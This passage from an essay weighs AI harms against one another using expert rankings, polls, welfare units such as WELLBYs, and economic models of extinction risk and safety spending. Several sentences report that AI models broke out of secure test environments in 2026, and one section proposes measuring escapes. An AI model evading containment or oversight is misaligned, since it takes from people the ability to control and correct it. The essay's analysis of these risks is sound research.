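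Other categories combine harms that this report compares. "Inequality and unemployment" includes lost jobs, worse jobs and "exploitative dependencies between workers and their employers", so its rating doesn't show whether the panel feared unemployment or exploitation more. "Loss of human agency" covers people who hand key decisions to AI, who feel disempowered, or who become "cognitively enfeebled", which combines the philosophers' worry about judgement with the political worry about control. Extinction has no category of its own, but is one possible outcome of misalignment, dangerous capabilities and weapons.

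A list like this is also a poor test of the argument that unemployment could lead to permanent disempowerment. An expert who believed this could have counted disempowerment under unemployment, where the chain of events starts, or under power centralization, where it ends, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

### Why overreliance came both eighth and twentieth

Each expert also saw all 24 risks and chose the three that most concerned them as causes of harm between 2025 and 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and "loss of consensus reality", in which people no longer agree on basic facts, tied at 21.6%. No risk was chosen by even three in ten experts, so the field as a whole has no single accepted ranking.

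Overreliance, the closest of the 24 risks to deskilling, ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity. The study defines it as trusting or depending on AI too much, emotionally or in a situation such as a medical emergency, which could lead to a loss of autonomy and social ties.

Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that some risks are especially noticeable to people who don't study them. Only the 111 experts who claimed to know about overreliance could rate its severity, but anyone could choose it as a concern. The other is that experts cared about something the severity scale leaves out.

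None of the scale's ten kinds of harm covers the loss of skills, judgement or friendships. If doctors in some country forgot how to read X-rays, the scale would record no harm until patients died or somebody lost money. This omission makes the second explanation plausible, but the study doesn't confirm it. One way to check would be to see whether the 111 specialists chose overreliance as often as everyone else did. If so, its prominence among non-specialists can't explain the gap.

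The two questions may also measure different things. People may reasonably be concerned about a harm because they see it every day, even if they don't expect it to be very severe. A university lecturer who marks forty essays written by chatbots has more reason to think about overreliance than about bioweapons, but doesn't have to believe that overreliance is worse.

### Rankings by evidence, research and market prices

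The order of harms also changes if we rank them by the strength of the evidence instead of expert opinion, as El Louadi does. His first level contains "observable" risks (the displacement of workers, biased systems and the concentration of power), and his second contains "speculative" ones (misaligned superintelligence and AI that improves itself). He concludes that governments should deal with the first level and that the second diverts them into science fiction.

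Ranking harms by observed evidence usefully shows which claims rest on observation, but it will always put an unprecedented harm last, however bad or likely it is, because nobody can observe it until it happens. El Louadi also applies his standard unevenly. Under "current impact", he lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" from displacement, which is a forecast about jobs people still have. The measured effects on employment are much smaller. For misalignment he writes "none observed", which was already debatable in November 2025 and is harder to defend after models broke out of their test environments in 2026.

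In *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026) counted how often researchers and other writers discuss each hazard that AI poses to workers. They found 216 sources from 2010 to August 2025 and sorted them into 14 categories, with many sources in more than one. The table shows five of the categories. "Primary research" means studies that collected their own data.

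| Hazard to workers | Sources that discuss it | Of which primary research |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss and a disrupted labour market | 120 | 40 |
| Stress and fatigue from more intense work | 99 | 52 |
| Loss of agency, autonomy and voice at work | 93 | 33 |
| Dependence on AI and deterioration of skills | 35 | 9 |
| Underpaid, precarious and hidden work | 16 | 4 |

Job loss appears in far more sources than any other harm, but stress ranks above it when only primary research is counted. This suggests that people write about losing jobs to AI partly because it is an obvious topic. Schulte and colleagues warn that the counts reflect the volume of literature, not the size or certainty of a hazard. They gave blogs and opinion pieces the same weight as experiments because they aimed to map the subject.

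The low count for underpaid and hidden work shows why the warning matters. A hazard can be rare in the literature simply because it is hard to study, and data labellers in Nairobi are harder for an academic to survey than nearby office workers. The count for deteriorating skills is already out of date because the search ended in August 2025, before most of the trials of programmers, students and doctors that now provide the best evidence on deskilling.

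Investors lose money if they are wrong, so market prices are evidence of what they expect from AI, but they are a poor guide to how investors rank its harms. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expected AI either to kill them or to make them rich within a few decades would save less, which would push up real interest rates. They concluded from the low long-term rates of the early 2020s that investors expected neither. But either expectation would raise rates, so rates can't show which one investors hold. Share prices don't rank the harms any better. A company's shares may rise because it has found a way to replace its staff, and no investor could collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct.

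These rankings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly address different questions. Schulte and colleagues could be right about what researchers study, and El Louadi about what has been observed, whatever the Delphi panel expects to happen by 2030. El Louadi and the panel do disagree about forecasts. Similarly, Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about jobs and extinction in podcast interviews disagreed mainly over causes and predictions. In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts' disagreements about who is vulnerable to AI were also largely factual, but their disagreements about who is responsible for preventing harm were largely moral.

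More evidence could narrow disagreements about forecasts, but it would help less in deciding where to rank overreliance among the harms, because that depends on whether losing a skill counts as a harm even when nobody dies or loses money.

### What the public worries about

In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked the American public and AI experts the same questions. The experts had written for or spoken at AI conferences, so they were more likely to build AI than the Delphi panelists were. Among the public, 56% were extremely or very concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. The two groups were much closer in their concern about AI spreading inaccurate information, with 66% of the public and 70% of the experts highly concerned.

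One explanation is that the experts know more about what AI can do. Another is that they have less to lose, since someone who designs AI systems is better placed to profit from automation than someone who answers phones. The poll results are consistent with both. Experts also differ among themselves, as Pew's seem much less worried about jobs than the Delphi panel.

Most polls ask about each worry separately, so respondents can express concern about all of them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% that it would be used to stir up political chaos. In a YouGov poll from the same summer, 43% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". These results don't settle whether the public takes extinction seriously, because 43% is a substantial share but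 well below the other two figures.

People seem much less concerned about AI when they have to choose between threats. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, and 42% chose nuclear war. These results are compatible with the YouGov poll, because many people can worry about a threat that few of them rank first. For example, if 70 out of 100 people worry about jobs, and 40 of those 70 also worry about extinction, but less, then 40% of the group worry about extinction even though nobody ranks it first.

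The order changes again when people answer in their own words. In June 2025 Pew asked Americans who thought AI posed a high risk to society to explain why. The most common type of answer, given by 27%, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. In the same survey, 53% of all respondents said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% said it would make them better. So members of the public share philosophers' worry about judgement. It may rank low in other polls because pollsters seldom offer it as an option.

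All of these polls came before the test escapes and resignations of summer 2026, which may have made people more afraid of losing control of AI. The effect of the question's format should last longer than the exact percentages.

Answers about how worried people are can also be hard to interpret. A warehouse worker may worry more about losing her job than about extinction because she thinks job loss is more likely, because she can picture it, or because a pollster has just mentioned it, and still think extinction would be far worse. The question "How concerned are you?" combines a harm's probability, its severity and how much it would affect the person answering, so polls that ask it can't show which harm is the greatest.

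### The charge of distraction

Some critics think warnings about extinction are themselves harmful. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A *Nature* editorial replied the next month that such talk suited technology companies and hindered regulation of the harms AI was already causing. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention from people who are suffering now.

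Richards and colleagues explain how this could happen. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a dramatic topic can crowd out a dull one even if nobody intends it to. El Louadi goes further, arguing that the fear of superintelligence diverts public funding, lets the largest companies pose as the only people who can keep AI safe, and persuades everyone else to tolerate present harms to avoid a future catastrophe.

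He calls these consequences "observable" but doesn't measure any of them. The closest he comes is giving figures for the growth of AI research spending, but that money overwhelmingly pays for building AI, so its growth isn't evidence that concern about extinction has taken funds from people who study bias or unemployment.

The charge combines two claims, that the danger of extinction is remote and that talking about it takes something away from other problems. Either could be true without the other. Some diversion of attention may be worth it if the danger is real, as when a hospital postpones routine operations during an epidemic, and talking about an imaginary danger does harm only if something else suffers. People who make the charge usually believe both claims, so they often take evidence against one as a denial of the other.

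Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Their *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various risks. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who had read about catastrophe should have been less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

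In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The experiments were large and preregistered, so they are good evidence against the idea that a new fear must reduce concern about an old one.

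The study is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants read only a few headlines and answered straight away. The survey also asked them about immediate harms by name. Someone who has seen superintelligence on the front page every week since 2023 may never mention bias unprompted, even if she says it matters when a researcher asks about it.

The experiments also don't show what happens to money, research effort or legislative time, which was Buolamwini's complaint. A person can worry about every harm at once, but a foundation can't give the same money to two organisations, and a doctoral student who spends four years on misalignment doesn't spend them on the working conditions of data labellers.

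Evidence about resources is patchy and mostly comes from 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In August the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Both facts count against the idea that concern about extinction had crowded out everything else, though the order and the grant might have done more for other harms without it. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November gives the idea stronger support, because three of its four sessions on risks dealt with subjects connected to catastrophe. The organisers said they had left present harms to other international bodies and national governments. Whether that was a sensible division of labour or an example of crowding out depends on whether those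 other bodies then did the work.

A proper test would follow grants, research posts and committee hearings over several years, and compare countries or funders that took up the subject of extinction with similar ones that didn't. It would also have to consider whether the two causes help each other. A law that made companies admit outside auditors could help uncover both a biased hiring system and a dangerous model. A politician who first read about AI out of fear of extinction might vote for that law because of its effect on biased hiring. But a committee with time for one AI bill a year would still have to choose between a law on dismissals by algorithm and a law on dangerous models.

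## Measuring the harms on one scale

A finance minister who has to divide money between job centres and AI safety research needs to know how much larger one harm is than another, and opinion rankings can't tell her. An economist would start by estimating each harm's expected loss:

expected loss = probability × people affected × loss per person per year × years.

If a harm has a 10% chance of causing a million people to each lose 2 units a year for three years, its expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 3, or 600,000 units. Choosing the unit is the difficult part, because any harm the unit doesn't measure will appear to cause no loss.

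### Money, healthy life-years and WELLBYs

Money is the most familiar unit, and economists can express even deaths in it. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers ask people what they would pay for a slightly lower risk of dying this year, or observe how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Money can also measure lost wages, but it barely measures exploitation. When Uber keeps more of the fare, the company gains what the driver loses, so the total stays the same.

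Health economists use the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life in full health. A year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. On this measure, unemployment matters only because it makes people ill and shortens their lives. Armitage (2025) argues in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* that mass unemployment caused by AI would be a public health problem for this reason. He wants health professionals to assess how automation affects mental health, but doesn't estimate the damage.

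The WELLBY is the broadest of the three units. It is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Britain's statistics office asks people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) lists having a job, the quality of that job, skills, and the ability to influence decisions among the things that affect wellbeing. WELLBYs can therefore measure some of the loss if people lose their say over society, but they would show no loss if people stopped thinking for themselves and were just as satisfied.

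| Harm | What money registers | What healthy life-years register | What WELLBYs register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Lost earnings and output | Illness and early death | Lost income, status and purpose |
| Deskilling | Lower pay and costly mistakes | Patients harmed by mistakes | Lost pride in one's work, if people notice the loss |
| Exploitation | Little, since one side gains what the other loses | Injury and trauma | Misery caused by bad pay and conditions |
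| Extinction | The value of a statistical life for everyone alive | All the healthy years people had left | All the years people had left, weighted by how satisfying they would have been |

Governments can convert one unit into another. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY. The lower end of its range matches the official value of a QALY as closely as possible, and the upper end comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. But conversion doesn't restore what the original unit left out, so a study that counts only lost wages will still omit the loss of purpose when its figures are converted into WELLBYs.

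### Mass unemployment against extinction

Suppose AI puts 100 million people out of work for five years. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *Unemployment*, report that being unemployed lowers life satisfaction by 0.71 points in Britain, 0.96 in Germany, 0.45 in the United States and 0.35 in Australia. What Works Wellbeing's *How does unemployment affect our wellbeing?* (2017) puts the difference between people with and without work at about 0.5 points. On the British figure, which is towards the upper end, the direct loss is

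100 million × 5 × 0.71 = 355 million WELLBYs.

This estimate is too low, because unemployment also worries people who still have jobs. In a British region of 1,000 people, if ten more people became unemployed, they would lose about 7 points in total, and the region as a whole would lose another 14. The second figure has a wide margin of error, and the Australian equivalent is indistinguishable from zero. If the British figure is right, it adds 690 million WELLBYs.

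Layard and De Neve cite a study in which each year of unemployment during the previous five lowered life satisfaction by 0.1 points, even after people found work. If each unemployed year stops having this effect after five years, someone who was out of work for five years loses a further 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 1.5 WELLBYs. Adding this loss for 100 million people brings the total to about 1.2 billion WELLBYs. The total leaves out lost income, which typically lowers life satisfaction about half as much as being out of work does in itself.

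For extinction, the number of people is 8.2 billion. Shulman and Thornley's population figures imply that the average American would lose about 44 years of life. People elsewhere are younger on average but don't live as long, so 44 is a reasonable guess for the world. Average life satisfaction across countries is roughly 5.5. If we count death as 0 on the scale, extinction costs

8.2 billion × 44 × 5.5 ≈ 2 trillion WELLBYs.

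The direct loss from unemployment equals the expected loss from extinction if the probability of extinction is about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,600. Including effects on other people and lasting effects raises that probability to 0.06%. Measuring the losses in healthy life-years gives a similar result. The Pennsylvanian men who lost long-held jobs at forty lost 1 to 1.5 years of life, so 100 million people like them would lose 100 to 150 million years, compared with 361 billion years for extinction. These losses would be equal if the probability of extinction were 0.03% to 0.04%. Most unemployed people probably lose less than those men did, but it is reassuring that this estimate is so close to the others without using any life satisfaction data.

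Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about six times the higher threshold, so on these figures extinction is the larger expected loss. This holds without counting people not yet born. But the estimate covers the period to 2100, and a later extinction would take fewer years of life from people alive today. If it happened in twenty years, they would lose at least 24 years each on average, just over half of what they would lose if it happened now.

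The ranking also depends on how much unemployment AI causes. If AI put a billion people out of work for twenty years, the total loss, including the effects on others, would be about 42 billion WELLBYs. An extinction risk of about 2.1% would have the same expected loss. That is above the superforecasters' estimate and below the AI experts' 3%. We probably can't learn much about a change this large from ordinary unemployment data. People might mind being out of work less if most of their neighbours were too, or much more if they expected never to work again.

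A loss that affects everyone for the rest of their lives comes much closer to extinction in size. If AI permanently lowered everyone's life satisfaction by one point, the loss would be 1/5.5, or 18%, of the loss from extinction. The two expected losses would be equal if the drop in satisfaction were 5.5 times as likely, for example if it had a 5.5% chance and extinction a 1% chance. One point is a large drop, and since about 2010 average satisfaction has fallen that far in only a few countries, mostly in or near war zones. A permanent loss of 0.2 points for everyone is easier to imagine, but it would have to be more than 27 times as likely as extinction to match its expected loss.

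### The point at which life is worth living

These results depend on setting the neutral point, where life is no better than death, at 0. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, explain that the value of an extra year of life is the person's satisfaction minus the neutral point. Thirty more years at 7 out of 10 are therefore worth 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, but 150 if it is 2.

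Surveys have put the neutral point from 0.56 to 6.05. The lowest figure comes from Ghana and Kenya, where researchers asked people at what point life becomes worse than dying. The highest comes from a survey that asked what level would make an extra year minimally acceptable. The eight estimates average 2.82. The British government's guidance cites an estimate of 2, from an unpublished study of 75 people. In the table, "unemployment" means the loss of 1.2 billion WELLBYs.

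| Neutral point | WELLBYs lost in extinction | Probability of extinction at which its expected loss equals that of unemployment | Permanent one-point loss for everyone, as a share of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 trillion | 0.06% | 18% |
| 2 | 1.3 trillion | 0.09% | 29% |
| 2.82 | 1.0 trillion | 0.12% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.2 trillion | 0.66% | 200% |

With the neutral point at 2, a universal one-point loss needs to be only three and a half times as likely as extinction to match it. At 5, the universal loss is twice as bad as extinction, because most lives are barely worth living. At 6.05, the average life has negative value and extinction would be an improvement. This is a good reason to think that respondents were reporting the level they would put up with, not the level below which they would rather be dead.

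Dupret and Plant regard a neutral point of 5 as "at least" a principled choice, since someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied might be said to have neither positive nor negative wellbeing. They also point out that it implies saving the lives of the many people who report less than 5 would be bad. A neutral point of 0 has the opposite problem, because it implies that no life, however agonising, could be worse than death. They conclude that the right figure may depend on what wellbeing is, which no survey can settle.

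When comparing unemployment with extinction, the choice of 0 or 2 as the neutral point matters much less than the probability of extinction. The choice changes the loss from extinction by about a third, whereas rewording a question changed American graduates' median estimate of the probability from 2% to about 1 in 30 million. The expected loss from extinction is far larger than the loss from 100 million people being out of work if the probability is 2%, but thousands of times smaller if it is 1 in 30 million. The neutral point matters most when comparing extinction with a lasting loss that people survive.

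### What risk would growth justify?

A calculation that includes only harms leaves out the reason people want AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs the risk of extinction against faster economic growth. In his model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, but AI also brings a one-off chance that everyone dies. Jones values a year of an average American's life at six times what that person consumes in a year.

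The largest acceptable risk of extinction depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds about the same satisfaction, the limit is 35%. If satisfaction levels off towards a ceiling, the limit falls to 4.9%, or to 1.9% if it levels off faster. Because of this ceiling, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% in the slower case and 2.6% in the faster one.

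Longer lives would justify far more risk, because extra years of life, unlike extra money, don't lose their value as people get more of them. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, the two lower limits would rise from 4.9% and 1.9% to 29% and 26.5%. Halving the death rate is a huge benefit to assume, though, and Jones presents the figures to show what the answer depends on.

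A small change in the risk can also reverse the decision. In a simpler version of the model, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year of use, it is worth running for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but leaves a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best to switch AI off at once. Jones admits that the 1% and 2% are made up. He also notes that poorer people would accept larger risks than rich ones, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

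The choice between AI and slow growth may leave out other possibilities. A forum post, also called *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends the model so that people can pause AI while they work on safety, and growth can speed up without advanced AI. This faster growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, since people would give up less by waiting.

### How much is it worth spending?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He values each life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the United States produces per person in a year. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit deaths from Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of people.

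In the main version of the model, the risk of extinction in ten years' time is 1%. Half of that risk would remain however much was spent, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. If future generations are ignored, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which in the United States is now nearly $5 trillion a year. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Caring about one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

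The best amount can also be zero. As an approximation, spending is worthwhile only if

effectiveness × years × value of the lives at stake > 1.

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, which is 0.5 in the main version. The period is ten years. The lives at stake are worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, after allowing for the small probability and for the half of the risk that nobody can remove. Multiplying these gives 3, so spending a lot makes sense. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be nothing.

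Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, which is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Spending more seems right if the risk is anywhere near 1% and there is useful work to pay for. The exact percentages are much less informative, because nobody has measured how effective the spending would be.

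Growiec and Prettner reach a similarly large estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that even at a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid extinction. But they assume that this sacrifice would guarantee a good outcome, so their estimate is the value of complete safety, which no one is offering.

Shulman and Thornley make a more modest case, using the methods governments already apply to road safety. Many people who worry about extinction are longtermists, who give great weight to the enormous number of people who might live in the long-term future. Shulman and Thornley argue that this reasoning would commit governments to extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject those sacrifices. So they instead ask what protecting people from catastrophe is worth to Americans.

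Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, such an event would kill at least five in nine. The lower risk would save at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of that would go to Americans who are already alive.

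The other inputs are cautious, and with figures that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. Health-service values give a less favourable result. At $100,000 per QALY, the benefit is $412 billion, only just above the cost, and at the older threshold of $50,000 it would be about half the cost.

The weakest input is the reduction of 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by judging that, of all the ways the world might turn out, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their cautious figures, the package would still pass if the reduction were only about 0.06 points. But their calculation reveals little about AI in particular, because they allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance and most of the rest would go on preventing pandemics.

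### Counting each loss once

Adding up expected losses goes wrong if some of the harms cause others. Suppose there is a 10% chance of mass unemployment, which would directly reduce wellbeing by 10 billion WELLBYs. If it happens, there is a 1% chance that it eventually leads to extinction, which would reduce wellbeing by 2 trillion. There is also a 0.2% chance of extinction from some other cause.

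The expected loss from unemployment itself is then 1 billion WELLBYs. Extinction caused by unemployment adds 2 billion (0.1 × 0.01 × 2 trillion), and extinction from other causes adds 4 billion, making 7 billion in total. We can divide this total by outcome, with 1 billion for unemployment and 6 billion for extinction, or by cause, with 3 billion for unemployment and 4 billion for other causes. But adding the 3 billion for unemployment as a cause to the 6 billion for extinction as an outcome gives 9 billion, because it counts the 2 billion for extinction caused by unemployment twice.

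Harms can be divided by outcome, to show what people stand to lose, or by cause, to show where prevention might begin. The arguments that unemployment could lead to permanent disempowerment are about causes, so they can raise unemployment's importance without increasing the total harm. Even a list of outcomes can count a loss twice, because extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment can overlap, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. For example, a civilisation might collapse and its last survivors later die out.

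The same double counting can happen with real data. Layard and De Neve report that the partners of unemployed people lose about 0.3 points of life satisfaction. Adding this to the 1.2 billion WELLBYs would count it twice, because the figure for the effect on the region already includes the partners who live there. The 0.71 points that an unemployed person loses also include much of the loss of purpose, so adding a separate loss of meaning would count part of her unhappiness twice.

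### Harm averted per dollar

Saeri and colleagues cite an international risk management standard that advises organisations to divide their efforts in proportion to expected harm. That would be good advice only if an extra dollar removed the same share of every harm. A large harm that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a small one with a cheap remedy. The UK government's *Green Book 2026* is closer to what the minister needs because it compares the costs, benefits and risks of different options.

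Suppose creating an extra year of work costs $20,000. A billion dollars then buys 50,000 years of work. Each year of work adds 0.71 points for the worker and 1.38 for the region, for a total of about 105,000 WELLBYs. With the neutral point at 0, spending the same billion dollars on AI safety would do as much good if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 1 in 19 million.

An extra billion dollars might not achieve that. Shulman and Thornley's assumption implies that each billion reduces the risk of a wider class of disasters by about 1 in 400,000. But safety research may achieve nothing, and some of it could even make AI more dangerous by helping companies build more capable systems sooner. If the minister thinks the extra billion would make no difference to the risk, she should fund the jobs, even if she considers extinction by far the larger harm.

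*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as unknown. In its model, safety research uses the same computing power that companies need to build more advanced systems, so doing more of it slows progress. The paper also draws on a distinction between risks that build up with time and risks that build up with progress. A pause in AI development only postpones the second kind, unless people use the time to learn how to make AI safer. How much harm a pause averts therefore also depends on how productive safety research is.

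### The missing estimates

For most of the harms, at least one number in the formula is little better than a guess. The table lists the most important gap for each harm, including the two threats that some writers consider deeper.

| Harm | Missing estimate | Study that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Years of work lost because of AI, after subtracting new jobs | Payroll and tax records linked to the dates when firms adopted AI agents, including records of people no firm hired |
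| Deskilling | How much losing a skill lowers life satisfaction, and whether retraining reverses the loss | A trial that randomises access to AI for a year or more, tests people without it, and then retrains them |
| Exploitation | How many people work on unfair terms, and how much worse off they are as a result | A representative survey of data labellers and gig workers in several countries, with similar workers in other jobs for comparison |
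| Loss of judgement and meaning | Whether people who delegate more decisions become less satisfied, or fail to notice a loss | A trial in which some heavy users give up AI advice for several months and outside judges compare their decisions |
| Loss of human control | The chance that people could regain influence they had lost | Regular exercises in which officials run public services without AI, and a historical study of how populations regained political power |
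| Destruction of humanity | How much an extra billion dollars lowers the probability | A forecasting tournament that asks for the probability with and without a specified safety programme |

The unemployment study would be the easiest to do, because the Danish surveys already provide much of what it needs, and adding the standard life satisfaction question to them would cost little. The main difficulty is finding a comparison group of workers whom AI hasn't affected.

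The extinction study would be the hardest. Researchers couldn't score forecasts of extinction itself, but they could score forecasts of earlier results that a programme should produce if it works. For example, forecasters could predict how often new models will break out of secure tests, with and without a training method. Developers could then use the method on some models and not others to see whether it prevents escapes. Forecasters would still have to judge how much a drop in escapes lowers the chance that everyone dies.

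## What a single scale cannot settle

Even if researchers supplied every missing estimate, the finance minister could reasonably refuse to rank the harms by their expected loss of WELLBYs. She might doubt that satisfaction is the right thing to measure, or that everything valuable fits on one scale. She and her advisers might also disagree about whether people not yet born count and how far to trust a number that is mostly guesswork.

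### Content without agency

Suppose an AI system chooses everyone's job, partner and vote. It chooses well, average life satisfaction rises from 5.5 to 7, and people really are as content as they say. For 8.2 billion people, that is a gain of 12.3 billion WELLBYs a year, and the scale records no offsetting loss.

The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, described in 1974, is the best-known argument that contentment isn't enough. The machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. In Nozick's 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, you enter for life and forget that you chose to. Most people say they would refuse. If they are right, something besides how life seems from the inside is good for us, and a satisfaction scale doesn't measure it.

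The intuition may be unreliable instead. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put the original case to 79 people, only 16% said they would plug in, but about a third of those who refused had ignored the rules, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. People may also prefer the life they already have. In De Brigard's simulation study, 87% chose to stay in the simulation if real life meant a maximum-security prison, and half did if it meant being a millionaire in Monaco.

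Weijers tried to remove these biases by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. Of those asked, 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people then chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people had no option to answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland replies that people who thought so should have split about evenly, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. That is a fair answer, but even a slight preference for reality would break a tie, so the result shows only that most people give reality some weight.

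Together, these small studies suggest that people value reality but many would trade it for a much more enjoyable life. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, likewise found that ordinary judgements about who has a "good life" depend far more on people's inner states than on their outward conditions. So a satisfaction scale leaves out some of what people care about, but probably not most of it. This counts somewhat against Krook's view that no reward can make up for lost autonomy.

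Nozick's machine also differs from the world run by AI. People in the AI-run world lack control, but they have real friends and achievements, unlike people in the tank. Nor has anyone replaced them with copies, as the aliens offered to do. Refusing the machine therefore doesn't show that self-government is good for people.

Objective-list accounts of wellbeing can count a loss of autonomy as a harm even to people who are content without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that, on these accounts, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better in themselves and not only because the person enjoys or wants them. Some philosophers include autonomy among these things. This helps with a case that is difficult for desire-based accounts. An orphan raised in a monastery could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea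 what either life is like. He gets what he wants, yet he might well be better off outside. People who grew up with AI making their decisions would be in much the same position.

Critics call objective lists elitist because they count things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. One reply is that an item on the list benefits people only if they want or enjoy it. But this reply gives up most of the complaint about the AI-run world, because its inhabitants don't miss making decisions. Defenders of autonomy probably do better to accept the charge of elitism and add that a government can think autonomy is good for people without forcing it on them.

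A list also needs a weight for each item. If self-government is worth 2 points a year, people who gained 1.5 points of satisfaction by losing it are half a point worse off, but if it is worth 1 point, they are half a point better off. It is hard to see who could supply the right figure, because people who have always or never governed themselves have nothing to compare their situation with.

### Values with no exchange rate

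Giving autonomy a weight assumes that it trades against satisfaction at some rate, which some philosophers deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example from Joseph Raz, in which someone chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the clarinet career, and it isn't.

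Self-government may have no exact value in money. Suppose a town can keep its elected council, or let an AI system run everything and use the savings to pay each resident £5,000 a year. One resident thinks neither option is better. If she still thinks so when the payment rises to £5,050, the options weren't exactly equal at £5,000, so that sum didn't measure what the council was worth to her.

Raz also points out that most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks refusing to put a price on companionship is part of being a companion. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, since anyone who took a well-paid job far from home would then be acting against reason. Laws against selling votes could similarly rest on the idea that treating a vote as merchandise is incompatible with being a citizen, without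 implying that a vote is worth more than any sum.

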